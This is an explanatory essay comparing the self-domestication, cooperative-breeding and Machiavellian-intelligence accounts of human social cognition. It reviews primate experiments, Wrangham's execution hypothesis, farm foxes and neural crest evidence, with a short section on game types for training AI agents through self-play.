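# Self-domestication and cooperative breeding as explanations of human cognition, and what they imply for training AI agents

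## The question, the rival explanation and the basic terms

Self-domestication and cooperative breeding are two hypotheses about why human minds came to differ so much from the minds of other apes. According to the first, natural selection favoured humans who were slow to lash out, much as breeders favour calmer animals. According to the second, the decisive change was that mothers came to rely on fathers, grandmothers, older children and others to carry and feed the young. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. In both, distinctively human cognition owes more to cooperation than to rivalry. This conflicts with an older and better-known account, in which primates became clever by outwitting one another.

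### The gap between children and other apes

Human brains are roughly three times the size of great ape brains. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested two explanations of human intelligence. The general intelligence hypothesis is that a bigger brain does everything better, including remembering, learning and planning ahead. The cultural intelligence hypothesis, which is their own, is that children start out with a special set of social skills and use them to learn everything else from the people around them. The two hypotheses make different predictions about children too young to read or do sums. If the general intelligence hypothesis is right, these children should still beat apes at every kind of task. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, they should beat apes at social tasks and roughly tie on the rest.

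The researchers gave one battery of 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Every participant did every task, which took three to five hours spread over several days. In the physical tasks they had to keep track of a reward as it changed place, pick the larger of two quantities, infer from a rattle where food lay, or rake in a reward with a stick. In the social tasks they had to copy a solution that someone had just shown them, find food from another's gestures, follow a gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The proportions of correct responses were these:

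| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| **All social tasks** | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Social learning | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind (reading goals and perceptions) | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The overall social score averages the three scales in the lower rows, and much of the children's lead comes from one of them, social learning, which had only three trials per participant. Without social learning, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. They are still ahead, but they do not score twice as high as the apes on every social task. All three species scored about the same on the task of pointing at a cup to request the food inside.

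Chimpanzees and children tied on the physical tasks overall, but their scores differed on individual tasks. Chimpanzees were far better at using the stick (0.74 against 0.23), while children did better on the other three tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the children's advantage on those three tasks allows a different explanation, in which humans may be specialised for understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They reply that this ability may have evolved first for understanding minds and later spread to objects, which is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

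Another objection is that humans designed and ran the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference when an ape replaced the human partner, and that the children were shyer in the test situation than the apes. The first reply is stronger, because an ape's boldness toward new objects is weak evidence about whether apes find a human harder to copy than children do.

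Even with these caveats, the difference to be explained is fairly specific. Before they start school, human children deal with objects about as well as chimpanzees do but are already well ahead at learning from others and understanding them.

### The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis

The rival explanation goes back to the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) opens with a story about Henry Ford, who is supposed to have sent inspectors round the scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never wore out, and then to have ordered that those parts be made more cheaply. Natural selection, similarly, should not maintain abilities beyond what an animal needs. So if primates are cleverer than finding food requires, their intelligence must have another use, and Humphrey proposed that they need it to live among other clever primates.

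Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the idea in their 1988 edited volume, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that primate intelligence evolved mainly for outwitting and manipulating group members and for forming alliances against them. Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Cooperation and human cognition*, describe the mechanism as an arms race. Outsmarting others gives an individual an evolutionary advantage, but the others are trying to do the same, so the standard keeps rising.

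Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, presents a much milder form than the name suggests, describing the challenge as one of "striking a balance between cooperation and competition" with many different individuals. A defender of cooperative explanations could accept most of this, so the disagreement is with the sharp form.

Field workers had many stories suggesting that chimpanzees understand what others can see, but such stories are hard to interpret. In one, a chimpanzee who had spotted fruit in a tree would not look at it until the others had gone. In the laboratory, however, chimpanzees had seemed surprisingly poor at judging what others can see. When they could beg from either of two people, they were as likely to approach one with a bucket over his head as one without.

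Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, suspected that the test was at fault. Chimpanzees compete for food, so an experiment in which a kindly human hands it out is unfamiliar to them. The researchers instead had a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food. The two waited on opposite sides of a middle room and watched under partly raised doors as a human put down two pieces. Dominants took almost all the food they could see and reach. On the crucial trials, one piece was in the open and the other was behind a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it.

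Subordinates went much more often for the piece that the dominant could not see than for the piece in the open. They might have been watching where the dominant was heading and going the other way, so the experimenters gave the subordinate a short head start that made her choose before the dominant came in.

In a follow-up, *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) tested whether chimpanzees also keep track of what a rival has seen a moment earlier. They always put the food on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers and varied only what the dominant had seen. In some trials her door was shut while the human hid the food. In others she saw the food go behind one barrier, and the human then moved it behind the other while her door was closed. Nine subordinates, in 33 pairings, got significantly more of the food when the dominant was ignorant or misled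 than when she knew where it was. They also adjusted when the experimenters replaced a dominant who had watched the hiding with one who had not. But they failed a third version, in which they had to choose between a piece that the dominant had seen hidden and a piece that she had not. The researchers attributed this failure to the changed nature of the competition, which may be right but is also a convenient explanation for them.

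Not everyone got the same results. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments with seven chimpanzees. They confirmed that subordinates end up with more of the hidden food, but they point out that this proves very little, because the hidden piece is the only one remaining once the dominant has taken the visible piece and left. The better test is which piece the subordinate goes for first, and here they repeatedly failed to find the preference that Hare's team had reported. The animals that did tend to approach the hidden piece first did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view.

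Braeuer, Call and Tomasello (2007) replied five years later in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*. They found the preference again and attributed the conflicting results to the layout of the space. They suggest that the layout changes how intense the competition is, and that in some layouts a chimpanzee can do well without considering what its rival can see. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, had already addressed the broader suspicion that the animals follow some learned rule about behaviour and understand nothing about seeing. They argue that one can always think up such a rule after the fact, but that there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it.

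On balance, the competitive tests are reasonable evidence that chimpanzees take account of what a rival can see, at least under favourable conditions. They do not show that the ability evolved because of competition, since an animal may compete using a skill that arose for another reason.

### How much the other side concedes

Advocates of cooperation mostly don't dispute this, and several of them ran the experiments. Moll and Tomasello think Humphrey was broadly right about primates, but they also draw on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children's cognitive skills take shape in their dealings with other people and with the tools and symbols of their culture. Humphrey and his successors were talking mostly about monkeys and apes, while Vygotsky was talking about humans. Moll and Tomasello therefore propose that social competition was the main driver of primate cognition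 in general, and that cooperation drove what humans have in addition: complex technology, institutions and systems of symbols.

This makes the dispute much narrower than it sounds in the slogans. Both sides can agree that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees was a shrewd competitor. They disagree about what happened in the human line over the roughly six million years since.

The evidence for this distinction is that chimpanzees, who seem so perceptive about rivals, do poorly with helpers. In one experiment that Moll and Tomasello describe, a human stared steadily at whichever of two containers held food, and none of six chimpanzees used the cue. They attribute this to chimpanzees' experience, in which nobody who knows where food is would advertise it. Chimpanzees and children also differed when a human partner suddenly stopped playing a game with them. Three young chimpanzees, all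 raised by humans, never tried to get the partner to resume, even when food was at stake, while every child aged 18 or 24 months tried at least once, sometimes by taking the adult by the arm. Three chimpanzees are a small sample from which to infer a difference between species.

The distinction between competitive and cooperative skill may also be less sharp than it looked in 2007. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos, who watched a treat being hidden under one of three cups and could have it if their human partner found it. The partner either watched through a window or had his view blocked by a solid screen. The bonobos pointed sooner and more often when he had not seen where the treat went, and the odds of a point were about three and a half times as high. On its face, this result shows apes inferring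 what a partner knows in order to cooperate.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, offers a more mundane explanation. The bonobos had learned in practice trials that a partner who saw the food being hidden would find it without help. When he had not seen it, staying still got them the food only a third of the time. They could have learned from rewards alone to point when he had not seen the hiding and not to point when he had. This is hard to rule out with three subjects and repeated trials. But if Townrow and Krupenye are right, humans differ from other apes less in the ability to read a partner's mind than in how readily and widely they use it to cooperate.

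### Temperament, care and shared goals

The self-domestication hypothesis relies on a distinction between two kinds of aggression. **Reactive aggression** is an impulsive response to a threat or frustration, as when a man who is jostled in a queue hits out. **Proactive aggression** is planned and serves a goal, often with the help of a coalition, as when a party sets out at night to ambush a neighbour. A species can be low in reactive aggression and high in proactive aggression. **Self-domestication** is selection against reactive aggression within a species, without another species controlling its breeding. What could have caused this selection in humans is a separate question.

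**Social tolerance** is the willingness to stay near others and let them share a resource without a fight. It is easy to confuse with generosity, but *Cooperative Breeding and Human Cognitive Evolution* (Burkart, Hrdy and van Schaik, 2009) distinguishes the two. A tolerant animal lets a neighbour take some of its food, whereas an animal with **proactive prosociality** (the paper's term is "spontaneous prosociality") brings the food over unasked and expects nothing back.

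**Cooperative breeding** is a breeding system in which individuals other than the parents help care for and feed the young. Burkart and colleagues treat it as one end of a scale. Chimpanzees are near the other end, since for at least the first six months mothers resist every attempt by others to carry off the infant. Marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys, are at the cooperative end because the whole group carries and feeds the infants. **Allomaternal care** is a wider term for care by anyone except the mother, including the father.

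**Shared intentionality** is the capacity and the wish to take part in activities with joint goals and joint attention. Two people carrying a table downstairs show it if each understands that they are moving the table together, adjusts to the other, and would help if the other's grip slipped. Simply walking down the same stairs at the same time does not require it. Burkart and colleagues think that apes have much of the required understanding but lack the wish, and that shared infant care supplied it in humans.

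### Three kinds of game

People who train AI agents by having them play one another must choose what kind of game to use, and many well-known successes have come from games that only one side can win. If human intelligence evolved through rivalry, evolution offers a precedent for using such games. But if the abilities unique to humans evolved through cooperation, these games may lack the selection pressure that produced those abilities.

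In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column.

In a **zero-sum game** one side's gain is always the other side's equal loss. Suppose that one animal hides food on the left or the right and another has time to search only one side:

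| | Search left | Search right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hide left** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Hide right** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so no outcome is better for both players than any other, and a truthful hint could only hurt the player who gave it.

In a **common-payoff game**, also called fully cooperative, all players receive the same reward. Two partners want to shift a heavy log out of the way, and either direction will do:

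| | Push left | Push right |
|---|---|---|
| **Push left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Push right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither partner has a reason to deceive the other, but the pair can still fail because there are two good solutions and both partners have to choose the same one. A truthful hint therefore helps a great deal.

In a **mixed-motive game** the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which can be told as a story about two foragers who each decide whether to share what they find:

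| | Share | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Keep** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each forager does better by keeping, whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0). If both reason like this, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each.

The Machiavellian and cooperative accounts don't correspond neatly to the first and second tables, respectively. A contest over a single piece of fruit is close to zero-sum, but group life as Byrne describes it is mixed-motive, because individuals have allies to keep as well as rivals to beat. Shared infant care is also mixed-motive, because every helper might prefer that somebody else carried the infant.

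**Self-play** means training an agent against or alongside copies or earlier versions of itself, so that its **co-players** (the other agents in the game, whether partners or opponents) improve as it does. An **autocurriculum** is the sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for one another. If a searcher in the first game notices that the hider favours the left, the hider has to change its habits, and the searcher then has a new problem to solve. This resembles the arms race of the Machiavellian account, except that in a game this small the players can cycle through the same few habits for ever without either becoming cleverer.

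## What could have selected against reactive aggression in humans

If humans domesticated themselves, something in their way of life must have left hot-tempered individuals with fewer descendants. Richard Wrangham, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, thinks this happened because men who could not beat a bully in a fight learned to plan together to kill him.

He first uses evidence from bones, genes and domesticated animals to argue that reactive aggression declined in *Homo sapiens* from about 300,000 years ago. He then goes through the possible causes and finds all of them inadequate except killing. One could accept that the decline happened and still doubt that killing caused it.

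### Signs of domestication in the skeleton

Charles Darwin noticed that domesticated mammals tend to resemble one another. Biologists now call the set of traits they are said to share the **domestication syndrome**. It includes tameness, white patches in the coat, floppy ears, curly tails, short snouts and small brains. Ears and coats rarely survive, so archaeologists who want to know whether an old skeleton came from a domesticated animal look for four signs in the bones:

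- a lighter body
- a shorter face with smaller teeth
- less difference between the sexes, because the males look more like females
- a smaller braincase

*Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) builds on the work of the anthropologist Helen Leach, who found all four signs in *Homo sapiens*. The earliest known fossils of our lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already have shorter faces, smaller teeth and weaker brow ridges than earlier humans. Wrangham therefore dates the start of self-domestication to shortly before 300,000 years ago.

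The braincase fits this date badly because it shrank only in the last 30,000 years or so. *One Health, Two Species*, a paper on ageing in dogs and humans, puts the loss at 10 to 15 per cent and treats it as part of human self-domestication. Wrangham himself notes that other researchers have challenged the significance of this shrinkage. Human bodies also became smaller in this period, and smaller bodies usually come with smaller brains, so body size may explain a modest reduction without any change in temperament. The early date depends on evidence from faces, teeth and brow ridges.

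Behaviour is harder to compare across species, and fossils don't preserve it. Wrangham reports that aggressive conflict within groups is a hundred to a thousand times as frequent among wild chimpanzees and bonobos as among humans. However, Wrangham (2021) acknowledges in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* that the relevant comparison is with earlier humans. Comparing humans with apes can't show whether *Homo sapiens* was any calmer than its immediate ancestors.

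Healed and fatal head wounds might show whether fighting declined. One study that Wrangham describes compared the skulls of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* and found injuries in about 5 per cent of each. The similar rates suggest that fighting did not decline, but many of the injuries could have come from hunting. *Homo sapiens* also had a lighter skull, which may have broken more easily, so similar injury rates could hide a decline in fighting. Wrangham calls the direct evidence inconclusive and relies on anatomy instead. He adds that living men with narrower faces tend to be less reactively aggressive, and that human faces have narrowed since Jebel Irhoud, but a tendency among living men is weak evidence for a trend across 300,000 years.

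### Two conditions for an explanation

Wrangham assumes that the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* lived, like most primates, in groups with several males and several females. One male becomes the alpha by beating the others one at a time, dominates all the females, and fathers more offspring than any other male. Chimpanzees, gorillas and savanna baboons all have such alphas. Selection favors reactive aggression in such a group because an alpha keeps his rank by responding violently to every challenge.

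An explanation therefore has to show why the best fighters stopped leaving the most descendants, and why this happened only in the line leading to *Homo sapiens*, since no other species of *Homo* is known to have the skeletal signs. Wrangham tests nine proposals against these two conditions, and the table summarizes his verdicts.

| Proposed cause | Why would the best fighters lose out? | Why only *Homo sapiens*? |
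|---|---|---|
| Genetic competition between groups | Peaceful groups might win wars, but violent ones often do | Chimpanzee groups kill one another at similar rates |
| Competition between group cultures | The same difficulty | Culture may have been too simple 300,000 years ago |
| Women choosing gentler mates | Bullies can force matings | No answer |
| People choosing gentler work partners | Bullies can seize the food | Only if a speculative change in food supply occurred |
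| Growing self-control | A self-controlled bully still gains from violence | No answer |
| Cooperative breeding | No answer | Proponents date it to nearly two million years ago |
| Denser populations | No answer | Populations were apparently sparse for much of the time |
| Lethal weapons | Weaker men can kill safely | Other human species had weapons too |
| Conspiracy through language | Weaker men can kill safely | Perhaps only *Homo sapiens* had good enough language |

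Some evidence from living societies supports female choice. Gleeson and Kushnick, whose work Wrangham discusses, reasoned that women with higher status are freer to choose gentle husbands, so large, aggressive men should lose their advantage. They found that men are relatively short in societies where women have higher status. Wrangham replies that the men in these societies were already tame. Among chimpanzees and chacma baboons, aggressive males routinely force females to mate. A woman facing an untamed male would have needed allies to enforce her choice, so he thinks female choice strengthened the process later but could not have started it.

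The psychologist Michael Tomasello makes a similar argument about foraging. He proposes that foods people could gather alone disappeared around 400,000 years ago, so everybody had to forage with partners, and bullies went hungry because nobody chose them. Wrangham points out that a strong enough bully doesn't need to be chosen, because he can take the food afterwards, as a male lion eats what the lionesses have killed.

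The group-competition proposals are based on the idea that groups with less infighting win their wars. Chimpanzees fit this idea poorly, since they combine violent alphas with the most lethal conflict between groups known in any non-human primate. Human societies that go to war more often also have more violence between individuals. In addition, a band of 25 to 50 hunter-gatherers takes in so many newcomers over its lifetime that selection between groups is unlikely to outweigh selection within them.

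Most of these objections rest on the same point, that a bully can take by force whatever others gain by being pleasant. This is a good objection if the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* had chimpanzee-style alphas, but no fossil shows a dominance hierarchy. If earlier humans had already eliminated alphas, perhaps with the help of weapons, Wrangham's first condition requires explaining something that happened long before the Jebel Irhoud fossils.

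Weapons do meet that condition, because a spear lets several weaker men kill a stronger one at little risk. But Wrangham objects that weapons appeared too early to explain the decline in reactive aggression. People at Schöningen in Germany had well-balanced wooden spears at least 400,000 years ago, and Neanderthals also had lethal weapons. Coalitions also don't strictly need weapons to kill, since chimpanzees, wolves and lions kill adults of their own species without them.

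### Planning the death of a bully

Wrangham's preferred explanation builds on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who studied how mobile hunter-gatherers deal with men who try to dominate them. The group first ridicules and reprimands such a man. If that fails they ostracise him, and if he persists they may kill him. Records of such executions exist for mobile hunter-gatherers on every continent, and aggressive bullies are common victims. Most often the group chooses one man in advance, typically a relative of the victim, to ambush and kill him.

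According to Wrangham, the same practice changed human temperament in four steps:

1. Language became good enough for men to find out who else resented the alpha, agree that he should die, and settle on a time and place.
2. Planning made the killing cheap, since the victim had no real chance to fight back.
3. Men who met every challenge with violence were therefore more likely to die early, and left fewer children.
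4. Over many generations the tendency to reactive aggression declined, and group life became calmer.

On this account, proactive aggression by coalitions made humans tame. Wrangham sees no contradiction in this, because proactive and reactive aggression depend on different brain mechanisms. He thinks the effects went beyond reducing bullying. Men who could safely kill the strongest member of the group could kill anyone, so it also became dangerous to be selfish, quarrelsome or merely different. Wrangham, following Boehm, traces conformity and the moral emotions to this danger.

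Chimpanzees sometimes gang up on males in their own group and kill them, yet chimpanzee alphas remain domineering. To explain why, Wrangham reviewed 13 cases of severe attacks that Boehm had collected, seven of them fatal. Observers saw five of the attacks from the start, and in four of those the victim had approached his attackers, which would be unexpected in an ambush.

The death of Pimu, an alpha male at Mahale in Tanzania, is the closest to an exception. He was grooming with a rival when, for no obvious reason, he bit the rival's hand. The rival bit him back and they fought. Nine minutes after the fight began, the rival had gone, but four other males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu on and off for more than two hours, and he died. Even here, the attackers took advantage of a fight they hadn't arranged, and the male who led them became the new alpha. The alpha won in seven of the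 ten cases that involved one. Thirteen attacks are few, and observers saw only the aftermath of three, but nothing about them suggests that chimpanzees single out bullies for death.

Wrangham acknowledges that he knows of no formal model of when subordinates gain by killing an alpha, and that an alpha who contributes to joint efforts might be worth keeping alive. Some researchers think that people had to become more tolerant before they could develop complex language, in which case conspiracies came too late to start the process. Wrangham's hypothesis requires the opposite order. It also requires Neanderthals to have had much poorer language than *Homo sapiens*, which is fiercely debated.

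In a paper that Wrangham discusses, Del Savio and Mameli propose a less violent alternative to execution, in which people ostracised bullies so effectively that aggression was no longer an advantage. Wrangham answers that nobody has shown ostracism to work without a threat of execution behind it, and that an outcast can come back and fight. His objection is fair, but nobody has shown that executions were frequent enough to select against aggression either.

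### How often bullies would have to die

Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of what "frequent enough" means. The following case is purely illustrative, and its numbers are invented.

Count an ordinary man's expected offspring as 1. Suppose that dominance multiplies a bully's offspring by 1 + *b*, and that with probability *k* his neighbours execute him before he has any. His expected offspring are then (1 − *k*)(1 + *b*). Selection works against bullying when this is less than 1:

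(1 − *k*)(1 + *b*) < 1, and therefore *k* > *b* / (1 + *b*)

If a surviving bully has 50% more children than other men, *b* is 0.5 and the group must execute more than a third of its bullies. If he has twice as many children, it must execute more than half. If he has only 10% more, executing about one in eleven is enough.

These figures are too low if bullies have children before the group executes them. Suppose a bully has already had half the children he would otherwise have had by the time the group kills him. Execution then prevents only the other half, so with *b* at 0.5 the group must kill two bullies in three.

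Executions only have to exceed the threshold slightly, though, to make bullies much rarer over many generations. Wrangham counts at least 12,000 generations since self-domestication began. If bullies leave just 1 per cent fewer children than other men and their sons inherit the tendency intact, the ratio of bullies to other men will fall to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value after a thousand generations (0.99 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.00004).

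The real execution rate is unknown because the practice tended to disappear very rapidly and ethnographers recorded little of it. The calculation also assumes that every man with a bully's temper acts like a bully. But a man who has watched an execution may decide to control himself, survive, and pass on both his temper and his self-control. If many men did so, executions would have favoured self-control more than a calm temper.

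### Selection for friendliness

Brian Hare gives restraint a larger role. In *Survival of the Friendliest* (2016), he proposes that natural selection favoured friendly behaviour within the group over aggression. He counts acts as friendly even when they serve the individual's own interests. He attributes human tolerance to people becoming less emotionally reactive, as domesticated animals do, and much better at inhibiting their impulses. He thinks this greater inhibition sets humans apart from every other domesticated species.

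Hare also focuses mainly on a later period. Human brains reached the lower end of their present size range about 500,000 years ago, but consistent signs of modern culture appear only around 50,000 years ago. Hare suggests that temperament explains much of the delay. As populations grew and people met more strangers, tolerant people could have learned from more of them, allowing inventions to spread and accumulate. Equally intelligent but more aggressive people would have had fewer people to learn from.

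Wrangham attributes the selection against reactive aggression to the killing of aggressive people, whereas Hare attributes it to the advantages of being friendly. Wrangham objects to Hare's account because even an alpha with excellent self-control gains by hitting back at anyone who threatens his rank. The two accounts could fit together if executions first removed the worst bullies and friendliness became an advantage afterwards, and Wrangham allows for something like this.

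Selection against reactive aggression may not always require killing, however. Hare and Wrangham have both argued that bonobos domesticated themselves after females began to defend one another against aggressive males. If they are right, one ape species became tamer without language or executions. Wrangham can reply that there is no consistent evidence that women in hunter-gatherer societies use coalitions to defend one another against aggressive men, while coalitions of men do restrain bullies. This reply holds only if people 300,000 years ago were like recent hunter-gatherers in this respect.

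### The farm foxes

Wrangham and Hare both rely on a Russian experiment as evidence for a link between temperament and anatomy. According to Harvard Gazette's *New wrinkle in tale of wolf-to-dog evolution* (2021), it began in 1958 and is still running. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his successors bred one line of silver foxes only from animals that approached people and showed no aggression towards them. They bred a control line without regard to how the foxes reacted to people.

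Hare reports that after 45 generations of selection, the tame foxes had more serotonin in the brain and weaker hormonal responses to stress. More of them also had white spots on the forehead, patchy coats, shorter muzzles, floppy ears and curly or shortened tails. The period in which cubs could get used to people began earlier and lasted longer. The breeders had not selected for any of these traits, which Hare regards as by-products of selection on temperament. In later tests of social cognition, the tame foxes were also better at following human gestures.

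The experiment can't show whether Hare or Wrangham is right, because the breeders selected for foxes that were attracted to people and also didn't bite. A fox that never attacked but stayed at the back of its cage would have met Wrangham's definition of tameness but failed the breeders' test.

A more basic problem is that the founding foxes were not wild animals. *The history of farm foxes undermines the animal domestication syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2020) traces Belyaev's stock to eastern Canada, where fur farmers had been breeding foxes in captivity long before the experiment. Some of the unusual coats and ears may therefore have been there from the start. The control line partly answers this, because white spots that came only from the farms should be equally common in both lines. But if a few founders carried a trait, chance and inbreeding could have made it common in one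 line and rare in the other.

*Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* (McCall, 2025) reports that Lord and colleagues went on to doubt that the syndrome exists, because they consider its definition too vague and its forms too varied. Wrangham replies that nobody expects every trait to appear in every species, only that the traits occur together more often than they would by chance. Selecting chickens for tameness also produces some of the same reproductive and physiological changes, which supports his view.

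The reply may be enough to defend the syndrome, but it weakens the inference about humans. Breeders can start with tame animals and check whether their faces are short, but palaeontologists have to infer tameness from short faces. That inference requires short faces to be rare in animals that did not become tamer, as well as common in tame ones. Wrangham argues that no other selection pressure is known to produce the whole set of traits, though he concedes that several unrelated adaptations could have produced it in humans.

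### The neural crest hypothesis

The inference would be safer if one biological mechanism connected temperament with faces. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch proposed such a mechanism in 2014. Neural crest cells form early in the embryo and migrate to many parts of the body, where they help build the face, the pigment cells of the skin and the adrenal glands, which release stress hormones. Breeders who choose tame animals may unknowingly be choosing those with slightly fewer or slower neural crest cells, and therefore a weaker stress response. The same shortage would then affect every other part these cells supply.

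White patches are the clearest case. They appear on the feet, the tip of the tail and the forehead, which are the last places migrating pigment cells reach. Wrangham considers this part of the mechanism well established. He describes the effects on floppy ears, short faces, small brains and tameness as "plausible but unproven". The argument about humans depends on the neural crest connecting two of these traits, tameness and short faces.

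Geneticists have found some support in cats, rabbits, horses, dogs, rats, buffalo and camels. For humans, the main evidence is a study by Zanella and colleagues (2019) of BAZ1B, a gene that regulates many others, including ones that control how neural crest cells form and migrate. According to Wrangham's account of the study, *Homo sapiens* has lower BAZ1B activity than Neanderthals and Denisovans had, so its neural crest cells form and move more slowly. He adds that genetic comparisons date selection on genes of this kind to between 300,000 and 500,000 years ago, which fits well with the date of the Jebel Irhoud fossils.

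This is the best evidence that something happened in the right place at about the right time. But researchers can't watch neural crest cells move in Neanderthal embryos, so they have to infer the contrast from ancient DNA and modern cells. They also can't tell from a change in a neural crest gene whether selection favoured it because it calmed people down, altered their faces, or had some other effect.

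Johnsson and colleagues, whom McCall also summarises, object that many common features of the syndrome have no apparent connection with the neural crest, and that there is little direct evidence that the same genes produce both the behaviour and the anatomy. In *The domestication of the wolf larynx*, Hansen, Grunstra and colleagues (2025) tried to answer these doubts by testing a body part missing from earlier lists of domestication traits. The vocal folds and the thyroid cartilage, which forms the front of the larynx, develop from neural crest cells, so if the hypothesis is right, they should be smaller in dogs than in wolves.

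Hansen and colleagues compared scans of seven wolves, 13 dogs with normal muzzles and eight French bulldogs. They grouped the bulldogs separately because breeders have shortened their faces so much that the airway no longer works properly. The normal dogs had larynxes that were about 8 per cent smaller than the wolves' and differently shaped. Their vocal folds were also shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the larynx, though the relative difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.064). The researchers conclude that the results support the neural crest hypothesis.

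The support is fairly weak. Hansen and colleagues' statistical models contain no measure of body size, so a smaller larynx may simply mean a smaller animal. The difference in shape is more interesting, because it did not depend on the size of the larynx, but the hypothesis gives little basis for predicting which shape to expect. *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* cautions that traits of recent breeds may not reflect what changed during domestication, and this applies to the larynx too. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they can't avoid because a larynx doesn't fossilise. Fitch, who helped to propose the neural crest hypothesis, is one of Hansen's co-authors.

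### Mating systems and robust faces

Gleeson and Wilson (2023) accept the domestication syndrome but attribute it to a different cause. Captivity changes which males breed, because males no longer have to fight rivals and females have less choice of mate. According to McCall's summary, Gleeson and Wilson think this disruption produces the shared traits through various genes, with no need for selection on tameness. If so, a shorter face is evidence of a change in competition for mates and may not be direct evidence about temper.

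McCall applies similar reasoning to humans. Where some men have several wives, others must wait years to marry, and these unmarried young men compete, often violently. He suspected that this situation is more common where people live far apart, and tested the idea on a database of 339 hunter-gatherer societies, leaving out 91 coastal cases for which population density is hard to calculate. Density was by far the strongest influence on marriage. For each additional person per square kilometre, his models predict a 74 per cent fall in the share of polygamous marriages and a 43 per cent fall in the average age gap between husbands and wives at first marriage. Each model used fewer than 90 societies because many records were incomplete, but the pattern for density held when he put the coastal cases back.

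McCall proposes that as human populations grew denser, more men married, competition eased, and the heavy brows and faces of earlier humans gradually disappeared. He offers several reasons why density would ease competition. In a small, isolated group, chance can easily produce too few men or too few women, and people can't move to another band to find a partner, as they can in a crowded region. A young man in a crowded region who takes risks to impress women is also less likely to stand out among his many rivals, though he is just as likely to get hurt.

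This is partly a reply to Wrangham, who had complained that the density hypothesis contains no process that works against alpha males. McCall also objects to Wrangham's own proposal. Human faces kept getting more lightly built long after language must have existed, and the change seems to have sped up in the last 12,000 years or so, which a single breakthrough in language doesn't explain. *Recent selection of candidate genes for mammal domestication in Europeans* likewise reports differences between Bronze Age and modern Europeans in genes linked to domestication and the neural crest, though this doesn't show that their temperaments differed. Wrangham answers that executions continued and that tamer people became better at organising them.

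McCall's evidence also has gaps. His models concern marriage, and he takes the link between polygamy and violence from other studies. Arctic hunters are an exception to the pattern. They live far apart but mostly have one wife each, probably because one hunter can't feed a larger household. Estimates of ancient population size are also poor. Wrangham cites genetic data suggesting that the effective population of *Homo sapiens* fell between 200,000 and 50,000 to 30,000 years ago, when faces should have been getting lighter in build. McCall accepts that his case is strongest for the late ice age and the period since.

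For that period, there is better evidence for population density than for executions, because archaeologists can at least estimate how many people there were. Wrangham's proposal still explains more directly what brought down the first alpha males, if there were still alpha males 300,000 years ago and their subordinates could talk well enough to conspire.

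## Whether tameness and tolerance improve social cognition

Selection against reactive aggression would explain why humans fight less, but not why young children are so much better than chimpanzees at learning from other people. To explain that, the self-domestication hypothesis needs the further claim that a calmer temper improves social cognition. Hare and Tomasello made this claim in 2005 and called it the emotional reactivity hypothesis. Hare has since built it into his account of human evolution.

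### How a calm temper might help

The proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. Selection reduces fear and aggression, so animals stay close to others whom they would once have fled or attacked.
2. They can now use skills they already have with these new companions. A wolf that follows another wolf's gaze, for instance, may start to follow a person's.
3. Some animals turn out to be better at this than others. Such differences had no effect while fear kept everybody apart, but now the better animals leave more offspring, and selection improves the skill itself.

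After step 2 the animals perform better, but only step 3 increases their ability. Step 2 is like calming a student who knows the material but goes blank in oral exams, so that her marks go up without her learning anything new.

Experiments measure performance, so to show that one group also has greater ability, researchers have to remove whatever might be holding the other group back and check whether a difference remains. For example, they can let wolves get used to people from an early age. In the human case, if being calmer only lets individuals use skills they already have, the ancestors of *Homo sapiens* must already have had most of the social abilities that children have now, and self-domestication explains only why people began to use them.

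### Fox kits and pointing hands

The Russian farm foxes offered a good test because their breeders had selected them for friendliness without ever checking whether they understood human gestures. Hare and colleagues (2005), including Wrangham, ran four experiments on young foxes. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes the experiments in detail.

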